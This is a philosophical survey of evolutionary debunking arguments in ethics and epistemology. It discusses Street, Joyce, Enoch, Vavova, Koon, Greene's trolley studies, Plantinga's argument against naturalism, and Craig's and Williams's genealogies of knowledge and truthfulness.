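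The second objection is weaker against naturalists, who identify evaluative facts with ordinary natural facts. If a person's good partly consists in living a long time, it is easy to see why noticing what was good for them helped our ancestors. Street replies that the problem recurs, because naturalists still have to work out which natural facts are the evaluative ones, and they rely on evaluative judgments that selection has shaped to do so. A different community might use "good" for different natural facts, and a realist has to say that at least one community is mistaken. Timothy Williamson defended naturalists against Street in *Good as Usual* (2025). In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) answers that even if people know mind-independent truths about what they ought to do, this knowledge does not settle what to do.

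### Giving up realism or doubting morality

Street concludes that we should give up realism. On the kind of view Street describes as an alternative, evaluative truth depends on which of a person's values would survive scrutiny in light of all the others. Selection helped give people the values they start with, and the truth depends on those values, so it is no coincidence that the two overlap. People can still make mistakes. For example, someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgment conflicts with their other values. A drawback of the view is that someone whose cruel values all fitted together would not be mistaken.

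Joyce instead doubts moral belief itself. In a passage that Sinclair quotes, he says that the evolutionary account leaves us with "no grounds one way or another" for maintaining our moral beliefs. Street and Joyce can agree that this account undermines moral belief if moral truth must be independent of our attitudes. Street is more certain that breaking one's bones is bad than that its badness is independent of our attitudes, so she gives up the claim of independence. Joyce's conclusion will seem more natural to anyone who thinks that morality requires this independence.

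Joyce's argument also uses a different empirical premise. While Street tries to explain why people tend to make certain judgments, Joyce tries to explain why they have the capacity to make moral judgments at all. In his account, this capacity evolved because it encouraged cooperation. Sinclair contrasts it with the capacity to form beliefs about boulders, which plausibly evolved in part because it helped people keep track of boulders. So an evolutionary explanation does not by itself discredit a belief.

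Joyce later went further, arguing in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* that there are no moral facts, partly on the ground that moral intuitions are untrustworthy. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, Jaquet (2025) finds Joyce's reasons for distrusting these intuitions unpersuasive.

### How much evolution explains

Street presents the argument as conditional on the evolutionary facts, and is skeptical about the details of the evolutionary story. Its outline is plausible for beliefs about survival, caring for children and returning favors. It explains much less about why someone opposes capital punishment or thinks that governments should protect privacy. Street allows that culture, history and reflection have also had a large influence on what people value, and suggests in a note that selection may above all have made people flexible about it.

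Neither empirical premise therefore covers all of morality, and Sinclair notes that debunkers usually fill the gap by assuming that the other influences had nothing to do with moral truth either. That may be true, but it needs an argument, particularly for reflection. Street's claim that reflection only sorts contaminated judgments assumes that selection distorted all the judgments people started with. If some of those were sound, people could use them to correct the others.

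Isserow argues in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* that the debunkers' histories of morality face substantial empirical challenges, and that we currently lack the evidence to choose between them and a history that would not threaten moral knowledge. This may not comfort the realist, because Isserow suggests that being unable to tell which history is right might itself lead to skepticism. Similarly, a driver who cannot find out whether her fuel gauge is stuck cannot fully trust it.

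### Adam's party and Bermuda

White questions whether selection explains anyone's beliefs in the way the debunker needs. Suppose Adam lets people into his party only if they hold a certain belief. His policy explains why everyone at the party holds it, but not why any particular guest does. One guest may have studied the evidence, and another may have picked up the belief from a magazine. Natural selection likewise explains why the population contains so many people who value their children's lives, but it does not follow that selection explains why you do, or that your reasons are bad.

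Street agrees, in a note, that selection explains patterns across a population and not "your or my or George W. Bush's judgement". The debunker can then ask what does explain each person's judgment. Presumably the answer includes inherited tendencies and an upbringing by people with similar ones, and the debunker will say that moral truth had no more influence on these than on selection. The party example does not help a guest whose own reasons are bad. It also shows that if Adam admitted people without regard to whether the belief was true, a guest should not become more confident on finding that everyone else in the room shares it.

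White's other reply concerns Street's analogy of a boat carried by wind and tides. A sailor who drifts to Bermuda has been lucky, but she can look around on arrival and recognize the island. The wind and tides explain how she got there but do not prevent her from knowing where she is. Similarly, people may owe their moral outlook to evolution and still be able to see that it is correct.

White concedes that the reply fails if there are fake islands that look just like Bermuda, since the sailor would then have had the same impression of recognizing it wherever she came ashore. This concession is important because other evolved creatures would presumably find their own values obvious too. Street imagines humans who evolved to be more like social insects, and who think their own survival is good only so far as it is useful to the community. They would also think they recognized moral truths,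 just as the sailor thinks she recognizes Bermuda. A realist who relies on recognition has to explain why our impression is better than theirs, preferably without assuming that we are right.

### Third factors

Some realists accept that moral truths had no influence on evolution but deny that our moral beliefs could therefore be true only by coincidence. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks the hardest task for a realist is to explain why normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. He proposes that some third factor might explain both the moral truth and people's belief in it, just as two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other if the same person set them both. He calls this a pre-established harmony.

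Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Keeping newborn babies warm is then good, because they lose heat quickly and warmth helps them survive. For the same reason, parents who felt they ought to keep their babies warm had more surviving children, so people came to believe that doing so is good. The belief matches the truth because both depend on what helps babies survive, even though neither produced the other. If babies had been in more danger from overheating, keeping them cool would have been good, and people would probably have believed that instead.

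Street argues that realists who abandon the tracking account must say that selection pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth. Third-factor accounts describe a relation that this argument leaves out. They do not vindicate everything that selection favored, since hostility to outsiders may also have helped people survive. But Enoch needs only a correlation strong enough to give people mostly sound starting points, which they can improve by reflection.

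The account assumes that survival is good, which evolution would have led people to believe whether or not it was true. Korman and Locke raise the same objection to it as to the argument that moral beliefs are safe. Someone who admits that moral facts do not help explain her moral beliefs already has a defeater for them, so she is not entitled to use the belief that survival is good as a premise.

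Korman and Locke give the example of Neora, who has a clear intuition that there is an all-powerful deity. She learns that she is part of a computer simulation whose designers could produce thinking inhabitants only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a deity. She accepts that the deity, if there is one, had nothing to do with this. Neora could reason that she was bound to be right, because nothing could easily have prevented an all-powerful being from existing and she could not have existed without the belief. They think that she should obviously give the belief up. Adding a common source for the belief and the fact would not help, since the proton in Jack's case caused both the streak and his belief in it.

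The best answer, from Vavova's 2014 paper, is to ask what reason evolution gives us to think that we are mistaken about morality. To estimate how likely selection was to mislead us, we need some idea of what the moral truth might be. Selection seems to have done quite well if we may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, and if we have to set aside every moral belief, we have no basis for saying that it did badly. Street's claim that we would need extraordinary luck to be right about morality treats the true values as if they were drawn at random from all the possible ones, including the value of screaming at purple things. This is itself a moral assumption that isn't especially plausible.

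Neora's case shows the limits of this answer. She cannot estimate how likely her designers were to mislead her without assuming something about whether there is a deity, but that does not entitle her to keep her belief. If she drops it, she can still weigh the other arguments about whether there is a deity, whereas someone who drops every evaluative belief has no moral considerations left to weigh. A realist could say that this difference lets people keep trusting their moral beliefs, while Korman and Locke would say that it only makes the loss more serious. The third factor cannot settle this disagreement, because it can explain the accuracy of moral beliefs only to someone who may still rely on some of them.

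### Debunking some moral intuitions and keeping others

Many people who use debunking arguments in ethics want to discredit only some moral beliefs. They usually target the intuition that certain acts are wrong even when they would save more lives. They hope to do this without discrediting utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, which builds on two puzzles about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is acceptable to pull a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. Far fewer think it is acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Greene's team scanned people's brains while they read sixty dilemmas and judged whether a proposed act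 was appropriate. Nine people took part in each of two rounds. Some dilemmas involved harming someone up close, as on the footbridge, some involved more remote harm, and others had nothing to do with morality.

The up-close dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion and less in areas associated with working memory. People also took longer to answer when they approved of an up-close harm, as if they had to overcome a first reaction against it. Greene argued that an alarm-like emotional response drives the judgment against pushing, and that the judgment in favor of saving more lives depends more on deliberate reasoning. The philosopher Peter Singer added that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to hitting and pushing, but none to pulling switches, because they lived in small groups where people could harm one another only at close range. He concluded that the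 aversion to pushing has no moral authority.

The finding about response times did not hold up when Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2009. They found that the difference came from a few scenarios that almost everyone had quickly rejected, such as killing a boss one dislikes. These were hardly dilemmas, and without them the difference disappeared. By then Greene had other evidence from a 2008 experiment, in which a distracting task slowed people's judgments in favor of saving more lives but not their judgments against it. The original experiment also scanned very few people, and its up-close dilemmas differed from the others in ways besides closeness. Some evidence supports the idea that the two kinds of judgment rely on different processes, but the original experiment is weak evidence for it.

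Better data alone would not discredit the intuition about pushing. In the lecture notes *Debunking Arguments*, Butterfill shows why with an argument based on Singer's work on famine. People judge it worse to let a child drown nearby than far away, even when saving either child would require the same sacrifice. Suppose that distance alone explains the difference in judgment. If distance does not matter morally, at least one of the judgments is wrong. That explanation seems to be mistaken, because Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann found in 2013 that distance made no difference once they separated it from things that usually accompany it, such as belonging to the same group. But even if the explanation were correct, the argument would still need the premise that distance does not matter morally, which no experiment can establish.

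The philosopher Regina Rini argues that this kind of debunking leads to a regress. The debunker judges that some influence on a moral intuition is morally irrelevant. That judgment also has psychological causes, so we can ask whether those causes are morally relevant, and so on. This would be a serious problem if every judgment needed its own defense before anyone could use it. In practice, people who disagree about pushing the man may agree that a bystander's distance from him is irrelevant, and the argument can proceed from there.

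Kahane (2011) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that evolutionary arguments like Singer's, which target particular moral beliefs, are incompatible with a more sweeping argument of the same form. If evolution's insensitivity to moral truth discredits the aversion to pushing, it should discredit any other evaluative belief that evolution explains. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to limit this conclusion by arguing that evolution cannot explain belief in universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's. Evolution would have favored caring most about oneself and one's family, so they think people must have reached this principle by reasoning.

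That may protect the principle, but utilitarians also need to know what is good or bad for people. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, argues that if evolution undermines partiality to oneself and one's family, it also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad. If that conviction can be defended, the argument against partiality fails. Evolution explains the conviction at least as well as it explains partiality, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. A utilitarian could accept Street's view that pain is bad because of the sufferer's attitude toward it. But Kahane points out that debunking arguments of this kind presuppose that moral truth is objective, so a utilitarian who adopts Street's view can no longer use them against partiality.

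Utilitarians can avoid this problem by leaving evolution out. They can argue that people treat two cases differently because of something morally irrelevant, such as distance. As Peter Königs describes the reasoning, when our intuitions about two similar cases differ, we assume that they have detected a moral difference, and we lose that reason for believing in one if they turn out to be responding to something irrelevant. Such arguments do not threaten the belief that suffering is bad. But they do not show which of the two intuitions to give up, and someone who thinks that using a man's body to stop a trolley is morally different from pulling a switch can accept all of Greene's findings and keep both.

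## Debunking arguments that prove too much

Debunking arguments often discredit more beliefs than the debunker intends. Singer wanted to discredit partiality, and Kahane replied that the same argument would discredit the belief that suffering is bad. A linking premise overgeneralizes when it discredits nearly every belief, including ones the debunker does not dispute. A requirement that beliefs be sensitive has this problem. A linking premise is self-defeating when it undermines the argument that uses it. The premise that any irrelevant influence discredits a belief has both faults, because such influences help produce every belief, including belief in the premise itself.

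### Demanding a guarantee

Debunkers often argue that evolution gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are true. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, points out that this counts against the beliefs only if people cannot rationally keep a belief without a good reason to think it true. The reason also has to be independent of the beliefs in question, or a realist could answer that pain is bad and that evolution led us to believe so. But nobody has an independent reason to trust perception. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have nothing to check them with. We would also have set aside biology, including the debunker's evolutionary premise. The argument does not need that premise, since a skeptic can demand independent reasons from someone who has never heard of evolution.

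A debunker may reply that evolution does give us reason to trust perception and simple induction, because animals that misjudged cliffs or expected predators to turn harmless left few descendants. White's example of Bill casts doubt on this reply. Bill knows nothing about evolution, yet he may reasonably expect the sun to rise tomorrow, so his expectation can be reasonable without support from evolution. The debunker can answer that Bill has also not learned of any reason to doubt his beliefs, and that people need such support only after they learn that their beliefs have a suspicious origin.

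White's Planet X example makes it harder to say what evidence about a belief's origins should make us distrust it. Suppose we know only that intelligent creatures evolved there by natural selection. We might expect them to be good at finding food, but nobody could predict from evolution alone that they would be good at science or philosophy. We evolved too, so if this were a reason to distrust our own science and philosophy, we would have to give up both the theory of evolution and the debunker's principles. The debunker can reply that our successful predictions and working machines are evidence that we are good at science, and that we have no such evidence about the creatures on Planet X. That is a good answer for science, but there is much less evidence of this kind for philosophy.

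White also considers a person who was nearly raised by people who expect an event less the more often it has happened. She reasons inductively, but she cannot show that induction is better than their method without using induction. Its past success would persuade only people who already reason from the past to the future, and the people who nearly raised her could say that their method has always failed and is therefore likely to succeed next time. Yet it would be absurd for her to stop expecting the sun to rise because she was nearly raised to reason differently.

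Someone whom these people did raise could defend reverse induction in the same way. One answer uses White's distinction between undermining and blocking. Reverse induction presumably never justified any belief, so the news about this person's upbringing has no justification to undermine. This answer assumes that some ways of reasoning are better than others even when their users cannot prove it to anyone who reasons differently.

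### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova thinks debunkers should rely on the weaker principle that she also applies to Cohen's Oxford education, which requires them to supply independent evidence of error. The fact that selection favored survival rather than truth is not enough, because the same is true of our beliefs about cliffs and tigers. Those beliefs are mostly accurate, since accuracy helped our ancestors survive. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova calls the missing premise Gap, the claim that the moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce are not the same as the true ones.

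Gap is plausible. Suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, but racial discrimination is wrong. Having as many children as possible may spread a person's genes, but nobody has a duty to do it. However, these reasons for accepting Gap are moral beliefs, which puts the debunker in a dilemma. If we must set aside all our moral beliefs, we cannot establish Gap. Vavova compares this to guessing whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing without any hint about what is in either. If we may keep some moral beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad, we can use them to check the rest. The debunker fails either way, so we don't need to settle whether Enoch may assume that survival is good.

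One answer is that we can discover that our moral beliefs are unreliable without assuming anything about morality. If someone decides who the nineteenth US president was by drawing one of 45 presidents' names from a hat, we know they are probably wrong, even if we know no history. Vavova replies that we know this only because we know the draw has nothing to do with who was president. The debunker would have to show that evolution had as little to do with moral truth, which requires Gap.

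*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) offers better examples. Madeleine hears the term "morphic resonance field" on a television show and asks her father whether she can reliably tell where these fields are. He says no. She has good reason to distrust her judgments about them, although she has no idea what they are. Koon also imagines discovering that aliens implanted our moral instincts, either to make us docile or through some chance process. It seems we should then suspend judgment about morality and stop trusting our sense of right and wrong.

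Koon thinks human evolution resembles the chance version. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives, but chimpanzees are far more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food on one side of the Congo River but did not live on the other side, where bonobos evolved. If a small difference in surroundings had such large effects, our own moral instincts could easily have been different.

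Madeleine's case refutes the general claim that people must know something about a subject before they can learn that they judge it badly. But she has a father who seems to know about the fields, and nobody can tell humanity how good it is at morality. The alien case has no such informant, so it is closer to what the debunker needs. Koon says that we need not assume that docility is not a virtue, and need only give the view that it is one about as much weight as any other specific view of morality. But anyone who spreads their confidence so evenly over all possible moralities will find their own morality improbable, whatever its origin. The debunker still has to explain what the facts about evolution add to the argument.

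A debunker could also accept some moral beliefs and draw a weaker conclusion. Suppose we judge by those beliefs that evolution misled us about outsiders, revenge and several other matters. We then have reason to be less confident of other intuitions that evolution explains and that we cannot check. Similarly, someone who has tested ten gauges from a factory and found six faulty should be wary of the eleventh. How wary we should be about morality depends on how many errors we have found. The argument cannot discredit the beliefs we used to find those errors.

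### Where the debunker's principles came from

Debunkers' beliefs about what counts as a good reason also have causes, and Street has extended her argument to such beliefs. For example, we treat the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat as a reason to expect that the next one will, and we presumably evolved to do so because it kept our ancestors alive. But the linking premise of a debunking argument is also a claim about when people have reason to believe something. Vavova concludes that a debunker who discredits all such claims can no longer show that they are discredited.

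Koon replies that a debunking argument's self-defeat does not make the beliefs it targets trustworthy again. In Koon's example, Eric has just formed opinions about several difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, a drug that distorts judgment about everything normative, including what it is reasonable to believe. He decides to suspend judgment about the moral questions. The drug may have affected that decision too, but it would be perverse to tell him to return to the opinions he formed under its influence. He should doubt both the opinions and the decision. Koon is right about self-defeat, but Eric knows what the drug does because he can read the label on the bottle, an ability Koon stipulates the drug leaves intact. We have no comparable description of what evolution does to moral judgment.

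Koon also points out that the objection mainly threatens debunkers who are realists about reasons for belief. Street is not a realist, because she thinks that truths about such reasons depend on our attitudes. She can therefore accept her own linking premise and say that only realists end up as skeptics. Vavova answers that Street must still give realists a reason they can recognize as good, and that she cannot do this after telling them to distrust all their beliefs about reasons. But if a realist's own standards implied that the realist should not trust them, this would be a serious problem for realism, even if it left the realist unable to rely on the argument.

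### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, wants to show that one of his opponents' views is self-defeating in this way. By naturalism he means the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He does not object to evolution, which he thinks God could have guided. His target is the combination of evolution and naturalism, and Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, outlines the argument in roughly these steps:

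1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is low, or we cannot tell what it is.
2. This gives anyone who accepts both a defeater for the belief that their faculties are reliable.
3. Nothing defeats that defeater.
4. So they have a defeater for all their other beliefs, including naturalism.

The case for the first step is that natural selection acts on what animals do, and on their beliefs only through behavior. If beliefs do not affect behavior, or affect it only through the physical properties of brain states and not through what the beliefs are about, selection cannot favor true ones. If beliefs affect behavior but do more harm than good, there is also little reason to expect them to be true. Even if they are useful, behavior also depends on desires, so a false belief can produce the right action. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man,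 Paul, who wants a tiger to eat him but runs away from every tiger he sees, because he thinks that one is unlikely to eat him and hopes to find another that will.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that selection can work only on variations that actually occur in a population. Zebras did not evolve machine guns to fight lions, because no ancestral zebra had one. Similarly, we have no reason to think that Paul's combination of beliefs and desires, though imaginable, ever competed with fear of tigers. Paul would also need a different lucky mistake for each of the other dangers he faced.

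Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, argues that selection could favor true beliefs even if a belief's content has no effect on behavior. He thinks content and behavior are conceptually linked. For example, if a state of an animal's brain reliably sends it to the river when it is thirsty, that state could hardly be the belief that the river is dry. If Law is right, Plantinga cannot freely vary the content of beliefs while keeping behavior the same.

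Fitelson and Sober also object to asking whether our faculties are reliable in general. People judge some subjects well and others badly, as evolution would lead us to expect. It would not be surprising if we were good at practical matters that affect survival and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They warn against reading too much into a low probability for this whole pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A theory that gives each of a hundred independent facts a probability of 99% gives all of them together a probability of only about 37%, but it may still be an excellent theory.

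These replies make it likely that evolved creatures would be right about practical matters such as tigers, but naturalism and evolutionary theory are not practical matters. Plantinga allows that selection might make our beliefs about survival reliable without making our abstract beliefs reliable. The naturalist has to say that people built science out of ordinary observation and reasoning, and corrected it by testing its predictions. This is a reasonable defense of evolutionary theory, but it gives less support to naturalism, which is harder to test.

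A low probability that our faculties are reliable would give the naturalist positive evidence of error, but if "we cannot tell what it is", the naturalist only lacks a guarantee, as everyone else does. Believers in God may think that God made their faculties reliable, but they use those faculties in forming that belief. The forum post *Probabilistic self-defeat arguments* adds that one could use the same argument against belief in a creator by counting the possible creators who do not give people true beliefs.

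Plantinga also offered a preliminary argument that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true, because they make reliable faculties unlikely and our faculties are reliable. Fitelson and Sober compare this to drawing the seven of diamonds and concluding that the deck was not standard, because the chance of drawing that card was only 1 in 52. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) concedes that he confused two probabilities in the preliminary argument, but holds that the main argument is unaffected.

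### Which limits are principled

A debunker can avoid these failures by limiting the linking premise, but needs a better reason for the limit than wanting to keep some beliefs and reject others. Vavova's demand for positive evidence of error is principled because it applies to every subject in the same way, and it still allows some debunking arguments to succeed. Vavova cites research in which people favored job candidates with stereotypically white names over candidates with stereotypically Black names and otherwise identical résumés. An employer who prefers Emily to Lakisha, and who already thinks that names are irrelevant, has good reason to distrust that preference, whether or not the bias evolved.

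On this view, an argument tends to lose force as it targets more beliefs, because people have fewer beliefs left with which to judge it. Vavova compares two people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne shares your other moral views and Clarisse shares none of them, so Anne's disagreement should worry you more. An uncomfortable consequence is that if all our beliefs were distorted, we could not get evidence of the distortion, and we might be reasonable but badly wrong.

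But the demand is too strict as a general rule. Norma had no evidence that Abe was unreliable about worms, yet she had to give up her belief once she could not trust Ben's assurance that Abe was reliable. She needed that assurance because it was her reason for trusting Abe, whereas people do not trust their eyes because of anyone's assurance.

This difference gives a principled reason to exempt perception, memory and induction from the demand for independent proof. Any test of them would have to use at least some of them, and a person who gave them all up could not investigate anything, including the origins of beliefs. Evidence of error should still count against them, as when an optometrist shows that someone's color vision is poor. It is less clear whether moral intuition qualifies. We can test it only against other moral judgments, which makes it resemble perception, but we could study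 biology without it. If being hard to test independently were enough for an exemption, a believer could claim one for a sense of God's presence.

Comparing domains is principled if the debunker applies the same standard to all of them and that standard is related to accuracy. Two such standards are whether beliefs of a certain kind have led to predictions that could have failed, and whether people working separately reach the same conclusions. Physics does well by these standards and astrology does badly. It would be arbitrary to require that moral facts cause our moral beliefs without requiring the same of mathematics, unless the debunker can explain why the difference matters. Philosophy does not do especially well by either standard, and linking premises are philosophical claims. A debunker who is only 60% confident that the lesson of Joyce's pill extends to moral beliefs cannot, by that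 argument alone, be more than 60% confident that those beliefs are unjustified.

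## Origins that support a belief

Learning where a belief came from can also be a reason to hold it more confidently. The driver who thought there was an even chance that her fuel gauge was stuck could be only 65% confident that the tank was full. If a mechanic then tests the gauge and finds that it works, she should be 95% confident. The mechanic has told her only what made the needle point to Full, and nothing about the tank itself.

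### Perception and induction

When someone sees a cat on a mat, light from the cat enters their eyes, and signals from the retina lead the brain to produce an experience of a cat. An empty mat would have reflected different light and led to a different experience. The cat therefore helps explain the belief that it is there, and the experience is far more likely if the cat is there than if it is not. Joyce's pill, by contrast, would have produced the same belief whether or not it was true, so the belief's truth did not help explain why anyone held it.

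But people could reasonably trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. A driver who never doubted her gauge is already 95% confident when she reads it, so the mechanic's report adds almost nothing. Similarly, the science of vision hardly affects how confident anyone should be about the cat. It is more useful in unusual conditions, where it helps identify which experiences to trust less. For example, it explains why colors are hard to judge at dusk.

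Quine gave a similar account of induction. People expect new things to behave like similar things they have met before, and he wondered why the similarities they notice so often help them predict. In a 1969 essay he answered that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment. He thinks natural selection presumably produced this sense, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature.

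Quine took the success of induction for granted and thought that Darwin's theory helped to explain it. He was not using the theory to justify induction, which would be circular because biologists rely on induction. White's Bill already had a reasonable expectation that the sun will rise, so he would gain little by reading Quine.

A favorable evolutionary account of how we came to make inductions gives some support for trusting them, because biologists might instead have found that animals with accurate expectations tended to leave fewer descendants. That would have been a reason to worry about our own expectations. Suppose someone is 95% confident that simple inductions are mostly reliable, and thinks a favorable account is twice as likely to emerge if they are than if they aren't. Finding such an account should raise their confidence to about 97%.

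Quine observed that color matters a great deal to our innate sense of similarity but very little in physics, and that scientists gradually replaced the innate standards with better ones. His account therefore supports our expectations about food and predators better than our beliefs about electrons.

### Teaching and mere transmission

An account of a belief's origin can support the belief even when the cause looks irrelevant. In the 1930s, geologists in South Africa were more willing than those in the United States to believe that the continents had moved. The South Africans worked among rocks and fossils that matched those in South America, and one of these geologists, Alexander du Toit, had gone there in 1923 to compare them. An American could have told a South African, "You only believe that because of where you live," but living in South Africa influenced the geologists' belief by exposing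 them to good evidence.

According to the reliable-process reply, an apparently irrelevant cause may have worked through a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, most people who believe that continents move do so because they learned it at school, and schools teach it because of what geologists discovered. But the reply succeeds only if the cause actually worked this way. It is not enough that a school could have influenced its students by showing them good evidence. Cohen could not easily give this reply about Oxford, because Harvard's students had seen the same arguments.

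One way to check whether schooling supports a belief is to ask whether the school would have taught something different if the evidence had been different. American geology students in 1950 generally learned that the continents stayed put, while those in 1975 learned that they moved. Between those dates, researchers had found matching magnetic stripes on the two sides of mid-ocean ridges, which made sense if new seafloor was spreading outward from the ridges. If a school teaches the same doctrine whatever anyone discovers, having learned the doctrine there does not support it.

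Agreement among people who were first taught something else supports a belief much more than agreement among graduates of a school that teaches it, especially if the school expels doubters or never lets students hear the best objections. Many American geologists, for example, changed their minds about continental drift when they saw the new evidence, although their education had inclined them against it. If the arguments for a doctrine convince almost nobody except people who grew up with it, their upbringing probably did more to persuade them than the arguments did.

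Students don't have to know the evidence themselves. A child who learns by rote that seven eights are fifty-six cannot prove it, but if the multiplication table were wrong, it would have caused trouble for everyone who used it, and someone would have corrected it long ago. The support for a taught belief depends on whether the people who passed it on, or those they learned it from, were responding to the facts. A former student who wants to check this needs reasons that are independent of what the school taught, so recalling that the school always described its critics as incompetent would not help.

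### Beliefs that supply their own favorable origin

Some beliefs, if true, make it likely that their origins support them. René Descartes found in his mind the idea of a perfect being, argued that nothing imperfect could have produced it, and concluded that God had put it there. Levin, a character in Leo Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, comes to see his moral values as evidence of divine revelation, which in turn supports the values. Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, treats both as inferences to the best explanation, so their strength depends on how much better their explanations are than rival ones. If David Hume was right that people form the idea of God by imagining human wisdom and goodness without limit, the idea is not much evidence that God exists.

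White uses the same kind of reasoning defensively, arguing that a theist can regard any natural cause of belief in God as God's means of producing it. Suppose Freud was right that people believe in God because they long for a powerful father. A theist can answer that God gave people this longing so that they would look for him. The chain of causes leading to the belief would then start with God, as the chain leading to the date in the book starts with Hume's birth. Moral realists who think that moral facts cause nothing cannot defend their moral beliefs this way.

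A theist can fairly reply to the argument that Freud's explanation of religious belief leaves God out. The explanation leaves God out only if God did not create the longing that Freud describes, and a theist has no reason to grant that.

However, the reply does not show that the belief is evidence for God. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that God exists. She thinks there is a 90% chance that belief in God would be widespread if God existed, and a 30% chance if God did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so learning that the belief is widespread should make her 75% confident that God exists. Psychologists then convince her that ordinary human longings would make widespread belief 85% likely even without God. The ratio drops to 90/85, or about 1.06, so her confidence should drop to about 51%. She can still suppose that God works through the longings, but the fact that the belief is widespread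 now gives her little reason to think God exists.

A theist can reply that God used the cause to produce the belief, whatever the cause is. A theist who has no other reason for the belief would be using this reply to ignore evidence. If someone discovered that a hypnotist had tossed a coin and made them believe in God because it landed heads, they could say that God controlled the coin, but this would not make the belief any more credible. The science of vision also relies on the faculty it examines, but researchers have used their eyes to discover blind spots, illusions and color blindness. A theist who will accept any cause as God's means cannot discover a fault in this way.

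A theist who has independent reasons to believe in God is in a better position. If an argument about why there is a universe makes it probable that God exists, it also makes it more probable that God caused the longing. The theist can then use White's reply to explain why the origin of the belief doesn't count against it, and rely on the argument about the universe to support it.

### From a need to a concept

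Some accounts of origins support a concept or a practice rather than a belief. In the simplest cases, people already appeal to the origin to justify the concept or practice. In *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, Queloz (2018) gives the example of Catholic clergy, whose spiritual authority is supposed to come from the Apostles through an unbroken line of bishops. Historians can strengthen or weaken that claim by investigating whether such a line existed.

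Craig (1990) asked why people would have developed a concept of knowledge, and answered with a genealogy that begins from a need. *Purity and Practical Reason* (Smyth, 2023) traces this method to Hume's account of property, and *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) sets out Craig's version in steps.

Craig's story starts with a small community of people who can talk, who cooperate, and who have different skills. One of them needs to know whether a tiger is approaching the village. She cannot see for herself, but a man at the top of a tree can. People in her position need to tell good informants from bad ones, so a concept for the good ones would be useful. Craig's interpreters call these good informants protoknowers. A typical protoknower is honest, within reach, and likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes. The inquirer can understand him, be convinced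 by him, and recognize him as a good source by some visible sign, such as his position in the tree.

The concept of a protoknower still differs from our concept of a knower. A hunter who saw the tiger but is now miles away is not a protoknower for someone who cannot ask him. People also apply the concept only to others, and don't distinguish an informant who is right by luck from one who is right for a good reason.

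Craig argues that ordinary life would gradually change the concept. When somebody asks who knows whether a tiger is coming, people have to consider whether they know it themselves. They also recommend informants to one another, and an informant who is good enough for an idle question may not be good enough for a parent deciding whether to move the children. An informant worth recommending to anyone, whatever the stakes, has to be very reliable, which rules out lucky guesses. Being recommended then itself becomes a sign of a good informant. When people act as a group, it may be enough that one member has the information, even if the others could not get it from that member directly. The mushroom pickers in Queloz's example are safe as long as one of them can tell which mushrooms are edible.

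In Craig's story, the concept of knowledge arose from the need to identify good informants. The resulting concept, like ours, applies even to people who will never tell us anything. Craig supports the story by showing how much it explains. Philosophers have tied knowledge to causal contact with the facts, reliable methods and good reasons. Each of these is often a sign of a good informant, but none always is, which would explain why every proposed definition has counterexamples.

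This community may never have existed, and Craig does not present it as a period of prehistory. He says that the circumstances that favor such a concept still exist. This matters because a need can disappear. A craving for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but that is a poor reason to indulge it where food is plentiful. Queloz calls this problem continuity failure. Craig's account seems to avoid it because people still depend on one another for most of what they know.

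Other philosophers think the main purpose of saying that someone knows is to signal that an inquiry can stop. Kusch and McKenna reply that the concept may have several functions. That is enough to defend the concept's usefulness, which requires only one important function. The philosopher Michael Williams raises a more serious objection. He argues that people could get the information they need without any word for knowledge. The villager, for example, could ask the man in the tree. If so, the need for informants does not explain why people have the concept, and Craig would have to rely on the later steps, where people recommend informants to others and need a word for what they are recommending.

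### Usefulness and truth

Bernard Williams applied Craig's method to truthfulness in a 2002 book. A community that shares information needs members who take care to get things right and who say what they believe. But if they value these habits only for what they gain, the arrangement is unstable, because someone who finds a good patch of berries does best by keeping quiet while listening to everyone else's reports. The community therefore needs people to value truthfulness for its own sake. In *When Genealogy Is Called For*, Queloz calls such practices self-effacing, because they work best when their usefulness is not people's main reason for taking part.

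Queloz generalizes from these examples that explaining an idea by a need it meets can strengthen people's confidence in it, often by removing a doubt. He takes from Bernard Williams the case of someone who suspected that justice had to be otherworldly if it was anything. This person might respect justice more after reading Hume, who explained it as a solution to conflicts over possessions. Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that an account tracing the idea to a sinister motive would not have this effect.

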